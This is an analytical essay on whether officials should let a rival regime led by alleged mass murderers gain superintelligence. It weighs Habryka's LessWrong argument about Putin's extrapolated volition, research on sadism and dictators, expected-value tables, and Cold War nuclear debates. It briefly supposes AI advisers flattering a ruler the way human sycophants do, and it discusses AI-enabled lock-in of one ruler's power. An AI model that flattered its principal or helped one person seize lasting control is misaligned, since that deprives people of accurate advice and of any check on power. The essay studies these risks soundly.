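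We should also distinguish beliefs about the facts from beliefs about whether helping would be for the best. Officials who reasonably believe that a government has killed nobody do not knowingly empower a murderer by helping it. But the prohibition exists to restrain officials who know about the killings and still expect the regime to govern well. If their optimism exempted them, the rule would stop only people who already wanted to refuse.

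### Who is a mass murderer

Researchers set very different minimum death tolls for mass killing. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues, who study why governments kill civilians, have required at least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years. A forecasting project at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum requires 1,000 within a year. Deciding which deaths count matters more than choosing a minimum.

Most of the victims of Mao's Great Leap Forward starved. The famine killed perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, while officials seized grain and the government continued to export it. A definition of mass murder limited to deliberate killing might leave these deaths out, which seems absurd given how many people died and how much the leaders knew. But a definition that includes reckless policies might also cover the British government during the Bengal famine of 1943, when up to three million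 people died, though historians disagree about how much that government was to blame.

The prohibition's purpose affects whether old crimes count. If it exists to protect future victims, past killings matter as evidence, so it should cover someone who has killed nobody but plans to, and might spare a killer who has changed. If it exists to stop people profiting from murder, a change of heart makes no difference. Existing laws on military aid differ in a similar way. As Just Security describes them, the Arms Trade Treaty bans exports when a government knows that the weapons would be used for genocide or other atrocities, while the US Leahy Law cuts off forces that have already committed gross abuses. The Leahy Law is a prohibition with a threshold, because the secretary of defense can waive it in "extraordinary circumstances". It also allows aid to resume if the foreign government is bringing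 those responsible to justice.

The best-known official findings about Russia and China do not allege mass murder, so they don't settle who counts as a mass murderer. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin after its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he was responsible for two war crimes, the unlawful deportation of children and their unlawful transfer from occupied parts of Ukraine to Russia. The warrant does not accuse him of killing anyone, and it is an accusation, not a conviction.

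In August 2022 the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. The office found that the Chinese government had committed serious human rights violations, and that its arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups might amount to crimes against humanity. It considered allegations of torture and sexual violence credible, and found credible signs that officials had coercively enforced birth-control policies. It relied partly on interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been held or had worked in detention facilities. The office made no finding of mass killing or genocide, and none about the guilt of Xi Jinping or any other individual.

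Someone may still have good reason to call Putin a mass murderer. He ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which UN monitors have verified more than 13,000 civilian deaths, and in 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for unlawful killings of civilians there. Prosecutors bring the charges they can prove, and powerful governments can keep investigators out. But these two documents don't settle whether Putin or Xi is a mass murderer, so a defender of the prohibition who applies it to either man has to state the evidence and the definition.

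The case against China's government is stronger if the prohibition covers institutions. The Communist Party that caused the famine still rules, and it still honours Mao, although in 1981 it officially admitted that he had made grave mistakes. Xi was a small child when the famine began, so blaming him personally would be unfair. But an institution can keep the habits and powers that made a crime possible after everyone who ordered it has died. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka suggests that much of what looks like a dictator's evil comes from what such regimes require of anyone who wants to stay in power. If so, the institution may be a better guide than its leader to how a regime will behave while it still has rivals.

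### Would the rule cover democracies?

If institutions are responsible for what they did decades ago, the United States also has a long record to answer for. Its bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and Anscombe described the later atomic bombings as mass murder. The United States also helped the Indonesian army while the army was killing hundreds of thousands of alleged communists. In 1999, a UN-backed truth commission estimated that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared in Guatemala's civil war. It blamed the state and its allies for 93% of the violations it documented, including acts of genocide against Maya groups, and found that US military assistance had contributed to the abuses. In March 1999, President Clinton said that supporting forces that committed such abuses had been wrong.

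A test based on current charges against individuals would not exempt elected leaders either. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. It alleges that he is responsible for the war crime of using starvation as a method of warfare, for crimes against humanity including murder, and for attacks on civilians. Israel rejects the allegations and the court's jurisdiction. If a warrant were treated as sufficient proof, the accusation of killing would be more direct against Netanyahu than against Putin.

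Defenders of democracies can reply that voters, courts and journalists make atrocities less likely to continue. This matters if the aim is to protect future victims, but much less if it is to deny murderers a reward. Elections also did not prevent any of the American actions above, and a government that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore its voters.

A ban on empowering any institution that has ever committed or supported mass killing would rule out both sides in many contests, so officials could not use it to choose between them. A narrower rule would apply only to the people who would hold power, and only if they have ordered or knowingly supported mass killing and nobody could stop them from doing it again. Officials would have to apply that test to their own leaders as well as to the rival's.

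## Whether a future under such a ruler would be worse than no future

Officials who conclude that a rival's leaders are mass murderers still need to know how bad life under those leaders would be. In the example of racing and yielding, yielding had the higher expected value only if v, the value of a future under such a ruler, was above about 0.47. Oliver Habryka and his critics had the fullest public argument about v on LessWrong in April and May 2026. They mostly argued about what a dictator would want after getting everything, including complete safety and unlimited time to think.

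### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tries to work out what a superintelligent AI system should do for humanity. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

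Extrapolation applies the same idea to much bigger gaps. The system works out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, and it predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. So killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

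This verdict depends on Fred's wish to be a better person, because the procedure counts only the desires that Fred would want it to count. If Fred were proud of hating Steve, the procedure might count that hatred and therefore permit the murder.

Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for humankind as a whole. "Coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's volitions, and he wanted it to be easier to block a wish than to push one through, so that a minority with strong objections could stop the system from doing something terrible. Under a single ruler's extrapolated volition, which Habryka and others loosely call a CEV, the people the ruler hates can't block anything, and their wishes matter only if the ruler comes to care about them.

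### Habryka's argument

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka imagines that Putin controls AI systems that do what he wants, no longer has to fear losing power, and can learn anything and make himself wiser. Habryka doesn't claim that all minds would agree about morality if they thought for long enough. He compares Putin's extrapolated volition with an empty universe, and with what a random non-human mammal or a current chatbot would want after the same process. The argument has five steps:

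1. Dictators reach the top mainly because they are competent. They may be crueller than average, but people tend to exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are.
2. Much of their cruelty comes with the job. Rulers who depend on a small group of supporters have to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever they would personally prefer. Habryka takes this from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith.
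3. Almost all powerful people have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. Without enemies or shortages, most would want a world full of flourishing people.
4. Vengeance doesn't grow with the size of the universe. A ruler who hates Bob might torture Bob forever on Earth, which would be horrible, but the rest of the universe could still flourish. Creating trillions of copies of Bob to torture would be a much stranger thing to want.
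5. Minds or animals designed for a purpose wouldn't suffer. The ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing.

Habryka said in the comments that arguments like these made him more than 90% confident about Putin in particular. But he was assuming that Putin had powerful, aligned AI to advise him, and he admitted that "most worlds where he ends up in power would probably be much dumber". Officials deciding whether to yield have to average over those worlds as well, so v could be low even if Habryka is right about Putin's extrapolated volition.

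### Who reaches the top

Even if Habryka is right that leaders rise mainly through competence, a rare kind of cruelty could still be eight times as common among them as in the population. Picking one person out of about 145 million Russians takes roughly 27 successive halvings of the population. If a political system used three of those halvings to select for a kind of cruelty found in 1% of people, 8% of the remaining candidates would have it, and the system would still have 24 halvings left to select for everything else.

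It is less clear whether politics selects for cruelty. Rising to power often requires hurting others, but people who enjoy hurting others don't necessarily have an advantage. One commenter compared this to baseball, where players have to run to get on base, but someone who loves running would do better to take up another sport. A sadist might waste effort hurting people and make needless enemies. Another commenter replied that a ruler's skills and vices are hard to separate. Stalin's paranoia, for example, helped him prevent a coup.

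Psychologists have mostly studied business people and volunteers. A 2021 meta-analysis by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that about 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but only 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. In 2010, Paul Babiak and colleagues applied that checklist to 203 American managers whose companies had selected them for development, and about 4% scored high enough to count as psychopaths. Karen Landay and colleagues combined 92 samples in 2019 and found only a weak link between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. These results are consistent with psychopaths being modestly over-represented among leaders. But managing a department is very different from seizing a country by force, and nobody has tested a representative sample of dictators.

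These traits are also hard to recognize from a distance. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they vary by degree and can coexist with moral convictions. A ruler who loves his children and believes in his cause could still have unusually little sympathy for anyone else.

### How dictators behaved once they were secure

If much of a dictator's cruelty comes from the dangers of holding power, it should decline as his position becomes safer. By the end of 1929 Stalin had defeated his rivals in the party, but the worst shootings came in 1937 and 1938, when he signed hundreds of lists naming about 40,000 people, most of whom the police then shot. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin wanted to get rid of anyone who might help the enemy in a coming war. If so, he still felt threatened. The shootings fell steeply after 1938, although the police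 murdered about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940. Victory over Germany made Stalin more powerful than ever, but he did not relax. The number of prisoners in Soviet labour camps and colonies peaked in the early 1950s, and in the last months of his life the police were torturing doctors to make them confess to an invented plot.

Mao caused most of the deaths under his rule through indifference and a refusal to hear bad news. In the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter. Mao purged him, officials became even more afraid to report hunger, and most of the famine deaths came afterwards. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, killed more than a million people. It fits Habryka's account better, because Mao was partly trying to destroy colleagues who he thought had pushed him aside.

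In North Korea, Kim Il Sung had removed his main rivals by the late 1960s, but his family has kept its political prison camps ever since. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated that the camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people, some only for what a relative had done, and that hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died over five decades.

A commenter on Habryka's post cited Stalin and the Kims as rulers who became more brutal and strange once nobody could check them. The history only partly supports this. They stayed brutal without serious rivals at home, but they never had the safety that Habryka imagines, because Stalin expected war and North Korea is a poor country with much stronger enemies. We therefore can't infer what they would have done with nothing to fear. Their history does show that some rulers keep finding enemies long after other people think they have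 won, and a superintelligence might not change that.

Other rulers did become milder. In 43 BC the future emperor Augustus and his two allies drew up lists of Roman citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward. After defeating all his rivals, he pardoned many former enemies and ruled for four decades with far less bloodshed. In the third century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in a war that, by his own account, killed 100,000 people. He then had an inscription carved that expressed remorse but also warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them. Both men controlled much of the surviving record, but they are still examples of mass killers who used their later security to govern better.

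One commenter looked at hereditary rulers who lived under little pressure and thought that about half ruled fairly well, while nobles controlled the rest. This was only an impression, but it seems we can't learn much more from history.

### Whether a ruler would reflect

Some critics accepted that Putin might want good things after deep reflection, but didn't think he would do them. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in the comments on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that people don't like changing their minds and might ignore an AI system that said something strange or implied they were bad. Putin might never send out probes to settle other star systems.

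Habryka replied that Putin clearly understands the value of intelligence and information, and would have centuries or millennia to seek more of both. A ruler would have to work hard to stay the same for that long. But someone can become much smarter without questioning their own values. People have a reason to make sure they keep wanting what they want now, and a more intelligent ruler would be better at doing so.

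Dictators also have unusually poor conditions for reflection. Democracy Digest's *Putin falls into the dictator trap* quotes Stephen Kotkin, a historian and biographer of Stalin, on despots: "The information gets worse. The sycophants get greater in number." CEPA's *Why Peace Would Destroy Putin* adds that in Putin's Russia the line between manipulation and real conviction has blurred over time. If so, Putin may have adopted some of his ruthlessness to keep power but could now defend it for its own sake. Aligned AI advisers could correct false information, but only if he wanted to hear the truth. A system that had learned to please him might flatter him as human sycophants do.

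A reply posted on LessWrong in May 2026 raised the further difficulty that the same ruler could end up with opposite values depending on the order in which he gained new abilities. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that the Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and give up his hatred in embarrassment. But if he first gained the power to edit his own mind, he might make his beliefs permanent before learning anything more, out of worry that knowledge would weaken them.

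Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases in which someone's extrapolated volition could turn out in several different ways, and thought that a system should wait or shut down safely instead of guessing when there is too much spread. A careful procedure would therefore detect that Hitler's values could be extrapolated in different ways, but Hitler might not choose such a procedure.

MinusGix, a programmer who answered the May post, thought the example assumed that someone had botched the process, since a better-informed ruler would find safer ways to protect important beliefs. Other commenters suggested that a ruler could undo each change after a trial period, or let an earlier version of themselves approve it. These safeguards would prevent accidents, but they would also keep a fanatic from learning enough to change their views. One commenter noted that religious people might lock in their faith.

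### Cruelty for its own sake

In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis objected that many people enjoy having power over others, and that they get something from frightening people that they can't get from being admired. Some also like having a group that everyone is allowed to mistreat. A religious zealot might want sinners to burn in hell because he thinks a just world requires it, and might still want it after losing faith in God. Another commenter added that a ruler with a superintelligence has more or less become a god, so a zealot who believes God is content to let people suffer in hell may see no contradiction.

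A more hopeful commenter divided preferences into those that people would drop if satisfying them stopped feeling good, such as watching films, and those they would keep, such as caring for their children. The desire to dominate others seemed to be of the first kind, so a ruler might be satisfied with the feeling of power and leave everyone else alone, though the commenter didn't want to risk the world on this. Habryka rejected the argument because the same reasoning would turn every desire into a desire for pleasure.

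Experiments suggest that some people enjoy hurting others. In 2013 Erin Buckels and colleagues offered 71 volunteers a choice of unpleasant tasks, one of which was dropping live bugs into a coffee grinder, where a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About a quarter chose to kill bugs, and they had higher sadism scores on average than those who chose something else. In a second study, volunteers could blast an innocent opponent with noise, and only those with high sadism scores were willing to do a boring task first to get the chance.

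David Chester and colleagues (2019) ran eight studies with more than 2,000 people and found that sadistic people felt pleasure while hurting someone, but only to the extent that they thought the victim was suffering. This counts against the hope that a cruel ruler would settle for puppets that can't feel anything, because a ruler who knew what they were might lose interest in them. The researchers also found that sadistic people felt worse afterwards. That supports Habryka, because people might, after thinking about it, give up a wish that leaves them feeling worse.

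Habryka doubted that anyone completely lacks concern for other people, and argued that psychopathy is probably a matter of degree. Steven Byrnes answered that this is no reason for optimism, because feelings toward others range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their pain, and a person could still be at the cruel end.

Some evidence also suggests that psychopaths can feel more empathy than they usually do. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands touching or hurting each other. Their brains responded less than other people's did, but the difference was much smaller when the researchers asked them to try to empathise. An all-powerful ruler might therefore be able to learn sympathy, but it isn't obvious why someone who had never needed it would try.

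### The dispute over fanatics

Habryka argued that creating suffering on a cosmic scale would probably take fanatical devotion to a vision, and that people with such damaged minds rarely hold on to power. Hitler is a counterexample. In the spring and summer of 1944, while Germany was losing the war, his government deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about eight weeks, which did nothing to keep him in power. Most of them were murdered at Auschwitz.

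Commenters in the same thread argued at length about how common fanatics are. Habryka had downvoted an essay on ideological fanaticism that described fanatics as people who have no doubts and defend their beliefs at all costs. He read it as counting more than 500 million people as fanatics, including 200 to 250 million Christians, and thought such numbers were at least a thousand times too high for people who fit that description. A defender replied that the essay's estimates used support for ideological violence as a proxy for fanaticism, and guessed that about a quarter of those Christians might fit the stricter description. Others read the description as an extreme case, with most fanatics falling well short of it.

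Habryka is probably right about the strict description. He pointed out that most people caught up in such movements mellow when those around them change. In surveys by American occupation authorities in Germany after 1945, about half of the respondents said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out, but most people stopped acting on such beliefs, and West Germany became a stable democracy.

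This is much less reassuring when there is a sole ruler. If fanatics change because other people push back, then someone who can silence or replace everyone nearby has little reason to change. The number of fanatics in the population also matters less than whether one of them takes control.

### Whether cruelty would grow with the universe

Habryka's point about Bob matters because the universe is so large. If a ruler tortures a thousand enemies forever but leaves 10²⁴ other people to live good lives, that future is very good overall under most ways of adding up value.

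Kaj Sotala thought that Habryka was treating hatred as too rational. In his example, someone obsessed with hurting Bob would torture him as severely as possible, then be furious that Bob wasn't suffering more. The only thing left would be to make more Bobs. Habryka called this a dysfunctional loop that most people would want to escape after reflection. Sotala replied that some people might instead notice that losing their hatred would be good for Bob, and guard their hatred for that reason. Such a person resembles the version of Fred who is proud of hating Steve.

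Another commenter accused Habryka of applying the argument about scale only to bad wishes. Habryka thinks a ruler who enjoys domination would have to care about "the full depth and complexity" of other people's suffering before filling the universe with victims. But a ruler would also have to care a great deal about other people's happiness before filling it with happy people, and Habryka assumes most rulers would. If selfish wishes are easy to satisfy, a selfish ruler might do very little with the universe, good or bad.

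Ruthenis described a future in which a dictator keeps nearly all the resources in reach to prolong his own life, and lives in a small bubble of people who exist at his mercy. Such a future would have no vast, happy civilisation to outweigh the terror. Habryka replied that most people want children and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe. This is a good reply about most people, but a dictator can want heirs without wanting trillions of free and happy descendants, and might see too many heirs as a threat.

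The history of genocide supports Habryka on one point: the Nazis wanted a world without Jews, and the Khmer Rouge wanted to get rid of whole classes of people, but neither wanted more of the people they hated to exist so that they could suffer. This is why MinusGix distinguished limited revenge from cruelty that grows with the population. He could just about believe that 5% to 50% of people would take revenge on particular enemies, or even a whole class of them, and otherwise create a good world. He estimated that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection.

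### Indifference to outsiders and animals

A ruler can cause a great deal of suffering without enjoying it. In Belgium, Leopold II had to work with an elected parliament. In the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and mutilated or killed people to make villagers collect rubber. Millions may have died from violence, hunger and disease, although nobody had taken a census. Bueno de Mesquita has used this contrast to argue that institutions explain leaders' behavior better than character does.

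This complicates Habryka's argument, which relies on Bueno de Mesquita's theory. In that theory, the need to keep power forces dictators to be cruel but also forces other leaders to be decent. A ruler with a perfectly loyal AI army would face neither pressure. Another commenter added that even dictators currently need most of their subjects to be healthy enough to work, and that AI would remove this need too.

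Habryka could answer that Leopold was greedy for money, which a ruler of the universe would have no reason to be. In a world of plenty, a ruler who cared even slightly about people could make them all rich while giving up almost nothing, just by telling the AI systems to make things better. This may be the best reason to think v is fairly high. But plenty would also make it easier for a ruler to be cruel, and it wouldn't help anyone the ruler didn't care about at all.

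Habryka expected that nobody would bother to create beings they were indifferent to. His critic on this point raised the case of animals. A ruler who loved wild nature might fill many planets with real forests and predators without considering how the prey felt. Mindless cows would suit someone who wanted only meat, but designing the suffering out of wild animals would defeat this ruler's purpose, because the animals would no longer be natural.

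Kind rulers might make this mistake too. Habryka's comparison was between Putin and nobody, but if most human futures would contain vast numbers of suffering animals, a free future may also be worth less than 1 on an absolute scale.

### What the guesses imply for v

Several people in these discussions gave numbers. All of them are guesses, and they measure different things:

- Habryka put the chance that Putin relishes other people's suffering for its own sake at about 3%.
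- The author of the May reply guessed that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others for no strategic reason, even after gaining godlike knowledge and complete safety.
- A commenter on that reply guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy. Because such people seek power, the commenter put the chance of getting a sole ruler like that at about 10%.

Habryka also placed Putin at roughly the 90th percentile for evil. If only 5% of people would be harmful after reflection, he probably isn't one of them, but if 50% would be, he almost certainly is. So two people can agree about how Putin compares with others and still disagree completely about v.

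Let q be the chance that the ruler creates a cruel future, and suppose that future is s times as bad as a flourishing one is good. If the future is worth 0.9 when the ruler does not create a cruel one, then the expected value of the future under the ruler is v = 0.9(1 − q) − sq.

| Chance of a cruel future (q) | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.84 | 0.57 | −2.13 |
| 10% | 0.71 | −0.19 | −9.19 |
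| 50% | −0.05 | −4.55 | −49.55 |

With Habryka's 3%, yielding is better than racing in the earlier example if a cruel future is less than about 13 times as bad as a flourishing one is good. At 10%, that limit falls to about 3.4. At 50%, racing is better whatever the value of s.

These figures generously assume that any ruler who isn't cruel creates a future nearly as good as a free world. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the ruler never reflects, or wants only personal comfort, and leaves a future worth about 0. With a 3% chance of cruelty, the remaining 47% adds only 0.42 to v, which is below the break-even point of 0.47 even before subtracting anything for cruelty. An official could therefore agree with Habryka that Putin is very unlikely to be a sadist and still have good reason to race.

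The evidence seems too weak to narrow v beyond a range from somewhat below zero to about 0.8. The studies of sadism measured how students behaved for a few minutes, and no dictator has ever been both immortal and safe. An expected-value argument for overriding the prohibition needs a reliable estimate of how such a person would rule, and nobody has one.

### When suffering counts for more

People also disagree about s. Anyone who thinks extreme suffering is much worse than happiness is good will get a negative v even if the chance of cruelty is small.

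Nick Bostrom had proposed that representatives of different people's values could bargain over the future, with a lottery to choose one person as dictator if they failed to agree. Yudkowsky thought an objection he credits to Thomas Cederborg was more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore give up almost anything to avoid it, and the 1% could demand the whole future in return for not creating hell. Yielding to a ruler whose character nobody knows is a similar gamble.

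Several of Habryka's critics did weight suffering this heavily. One said that preventing the eternal torture of some people was more important than creating a wonderful future for others. Habryka thought this was confused, and asked whether they would want an almost perfect life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most people would probably want such a life.

The critic answered that the question relies on three assumptions: that endless torture is only many very short tortures, that we can add up good and bad moments within a life, and that we can add them up across different people. The last is the most doubtful. In Habryka's example, the person who suffers also gets the wonderful life, whereas Bob gets only the torture. Nozick's complaint about treating society as one large person therefore applies to Bob's case.

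Another, more moderate commenter would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physics allowed, but didn't want to impose that preference on people already alive. If people were willing to risk terrible outcomes for the chance of a good future, without knowing who would suffer, the commenter would accept their choice, especially if each of them could opt out. Officials who yield can't offer anyone that option, because the ruler would decide whether people could leave, or even die.

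## The Cold War argument over Soviet rule and nuclear extinction

Western writers argued about a similar choice during the Cold War. If the West kept its nuclear weapons, a war might kill everyone, but if it gave them up and the Soviet Union did not, Soviet leaders might rule the world. Stalin's government had killed millions of people, and Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union in 1958, had helped carry out the purges of the 1930s.

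People commonly asked whether it was better to be "red" or dead. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) pointed out that this oversimplifies the choice, because no policy offered a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. Disarming made domination more likely, while staying armed was thought to prevent it at some risk of war. Weighing those risks still required comparing how bad the two outcomes would be.

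### Russell's case for threatening war

In the 1940s, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war, although most people remember him as someone who preferred Soviet rule to nuclear war. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) describes his article from October 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Russell wrote that he would prefer the chaos of atomic war to worldwide rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. He proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join or fight.

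Lackey finds a utilitarian argument behind this. Once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs too, a war in which both sides used them was likely sooner or later. A short war in which only one side had them would be less bad, so if those were the only possibilities, the short war was better. Russell also hoped the threat alone would make Soviet leaders accept international control of atomic energy.

Scholars disagree about how far Russell went. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was that the West should go to war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and that it probably would accept. Perkins thinks this is much easier to defend than a threat you expect to have to carry out. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, likewise argues that Russell made the threat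 to prevent war. Lackey, however, sees little difference between planning to bomb a country and planning to bomb it unless it gives up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, and could have stayed socialist.

The best evidence for the harsher view is a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*. Russell wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong. He warned that Soviet forces might overrun Western Europe and send nearly all its educated people to labour camps, where most would die. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote, but he preferred to wait until the West could defend itself better.

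Russell also wrongly assumed that atomic bombs would give the United States a quick victory. According to Lackey, it had only 13 of them in 1947 and at most 50 in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, no American bomber completed its mission as planned. A 1949 military report concluded that even 100 accurately placed bombs would not stop the Red Army from moving west. The war Russell was willing to risk could therefore have killed vast numbers of Russians and still ended with Soviet troops occupying Western Europe. He could not have known the size of the American stockpile, which was secret, but he could have taken that uncertainty into account.

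The Spectator (1996) reports that Russell changed his mind only after the Soviet Union had developed the hydrogen bomb. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said that it was "entirely true" and that he didn't repent of it. He could reasonably defend the change, since he had compared likely results both times and the weapons had changed. But the change also shows how unstable expected-value reasoning can be as a guide to dealing with a murderous government. That reasoning led him to favour threatening the Soviet Union with atomic war and then, about ten years later, to prefer Soviet rule to the risk of such a war.

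### The exchange in The New Leader

On 7 April 1958 the American magazine *The New Leader* published an article by the philosopher Sidney Hook on foreign policy and survival. The editor sent Bertrand Russell a copy within days, according to BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence. Russell replied in May and Hook answered him. The exchange continued in July, when Russell's "Freedom to Survive" appeared with Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

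Russell expected that Soviet rule would eventually improve or end. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalls arguing that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, the future may be far better than the past. His example was the Mongol Empire, where only a generation separated the horrors of Genghis Khan from the admirable reign of Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found many counterexamples, and that his appeal to hope "was not a logical argument". He was more confident in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), where he wrote that the dreadful tyrannies of the past had, in time, "been reformed or swept away".

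Other people who wanted the West to disarm made the same assumption. *Quick and the Dead*, an article from the time, describes the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which Russell helped to lead, as asking the West to risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union. A letter in The Spectator (1958) called the conflict "relatively ephemeral" compared with a human enterprise that had lasted a million years.

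Hook thought that Soviet rule over the whole world would be much harder to end than earlier tyrannies. In a later article, Hook (1962) argued that resistance movements in Nazi-occupied Europe had relied on countries that were still free or still fighting Hitler, and a communist world would have no such countries. Communist dictatorships, he argued, also organise fake resistance movements to catch their opponents. If a real one survived, a government with the only nuclear weapons could order any community that sheltered it to hand over the rebels or be destroyed. Hook added that people who had disarmed to avoid nuclear destruction would have the same reason to hand over the rebels.

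This is a good reply to Russell's historical examples, because no past tyrant ruled the whole world. It is also an early version of the lock-in argument, with informers and nuclear weapons in the role that later writers gave to AI.

They disagreed just as much about the risk of war. Russell wrote in 1961 that American bombers stood ready to retaliate at once, and that radar operators had mistaken flights of birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles. He thought an accidental war was not very probable in any one month, but "almost a certainty" over the years that people expected the Cold War to last.

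He was less sure that a war would kill everyone, and thought it might instead leave a few scattered bands of survivors. At best, he thought, it would produce harsh dictatorships that rationed everything people needed. So a nuclear war fought for liberty could not bring it, even if humanity survived. Neither man knew about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which scientists first described in detail in 1983.

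Hook was convinced there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He thought that promising to disarm whatever happened would only encourage Soviet leaders to refuse a fair agreement. Surrender might not even bring safety, because the West could end up "both Red and Dead". This became more plausible in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, although both countries were communist and had nuclear weapons.

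Hook called it "patently absurd" to say that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror might last until both sides agreed to disarm. But he didn't think survival justified everything. In 1958 he wrote that people who would do anything to live would betray any person or cause. Russell left out most of this case when he described Hook as thinking Soviet rule so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist.

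A hypothetical example shows how much their predictions mattered. Suppose disarming gives an 80% chance of Soviet world rule, a 19% chance of continued freedom and a 1% chance of extinction. If a free future is worth 1, a future that begins with Soviet rule is worth v and extinction is worth 0, disarming has an expected value of 0.19 + 0.8v. Suppose also that staying armed leads to either extinction or continued freedom.

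| Chance of extinction if the West stays armed | Disarming has the higher expected value if v is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 90% | −0.11 |

Someone who shared Hook's confidence about the risk would stay armed even if Soviet rule were quite mild, while someone who thought extinction almost certain would disarm even if Soviet rule were slightly worse than extinction. The length of Soviet rule affects v. If it lasted a century and a very long free future followed, v would be close to 1, and a 10% risk of extinction would justify disarming.

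### Whether survival is worth any price

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had lived under the Nazis and in 1945 saw foreign armies free his country. In *The Question of German Guilt*, quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he warned that if the English-speaking countries also became dictatorships, there would "no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". He granted that people can't be enslaved forever, but thought this would be a very distant comfort.

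In a 1958 book on the atom bomb, Jaspers treated totalitarian rule as a danger on the same scale as extinction in an atomic war, because it could destroy what makes life worth living. He thought that people need freedom to think and to decide how to live, and that a government that controls everything leaves them with mere existence. He therefore did not think that people must do whatever survival requires.

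Jaspers did not conclude that the West should choose war. According to Andren, he thought extermination was the most likely outcome, but hoped states would escape it by accepting treaties and shared institutions that limited their sovereignty. He also thought this would require a change of heart in ordinary people.

His argument gives a reason to think v is low while total rule lasts, but his concession about slavery counts the other way. The concession offers little comfort to people who would live and die under the regime, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cares about the long run. It's also doubtful that life under the Soviet government of 1958 fitted Jaspers's description, since few of the more than 200 million people living there would have agreed that their lives were worth nothing.

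Hannah Arendt, a former student of Jaspers, argued in *On Revolution* (1963) that risking your own life for freedom is very different from risking the existence of the human species. Russell made a related point about the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who asked for liberty or death. Henry's death might have helped free other Americans, but nobody would be freed if everyone died.

### Choosing between two disasters

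In 1980 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka tried to work out how a utilitarian should choose when nobody can measure the risks. Keeping a nuclear deterrent risked nuclear war, while giving it up risked domination by the other superpower, a lesser disaster but a more likely one. Kavka thought expected value couldn't plausibly settle the choice, since people had no reliable figures for the probabilities or values of the outcomes. He also rejected "maximin", the rule of choosing the course whose worst outcome is least bad, which would require disarming however small the risk of war.

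Kavka proposed a different rule for cases where people can't put reliable numbers on the disasters but can tell which course is more likely to end in one. He argued that they should take the course with the lowest total chance of disaster. He thought disarming was more likely to lead to Soviet domination than deterrence was to lead to nuclear war, so he concluded that a utilitarian could accept deterrence.

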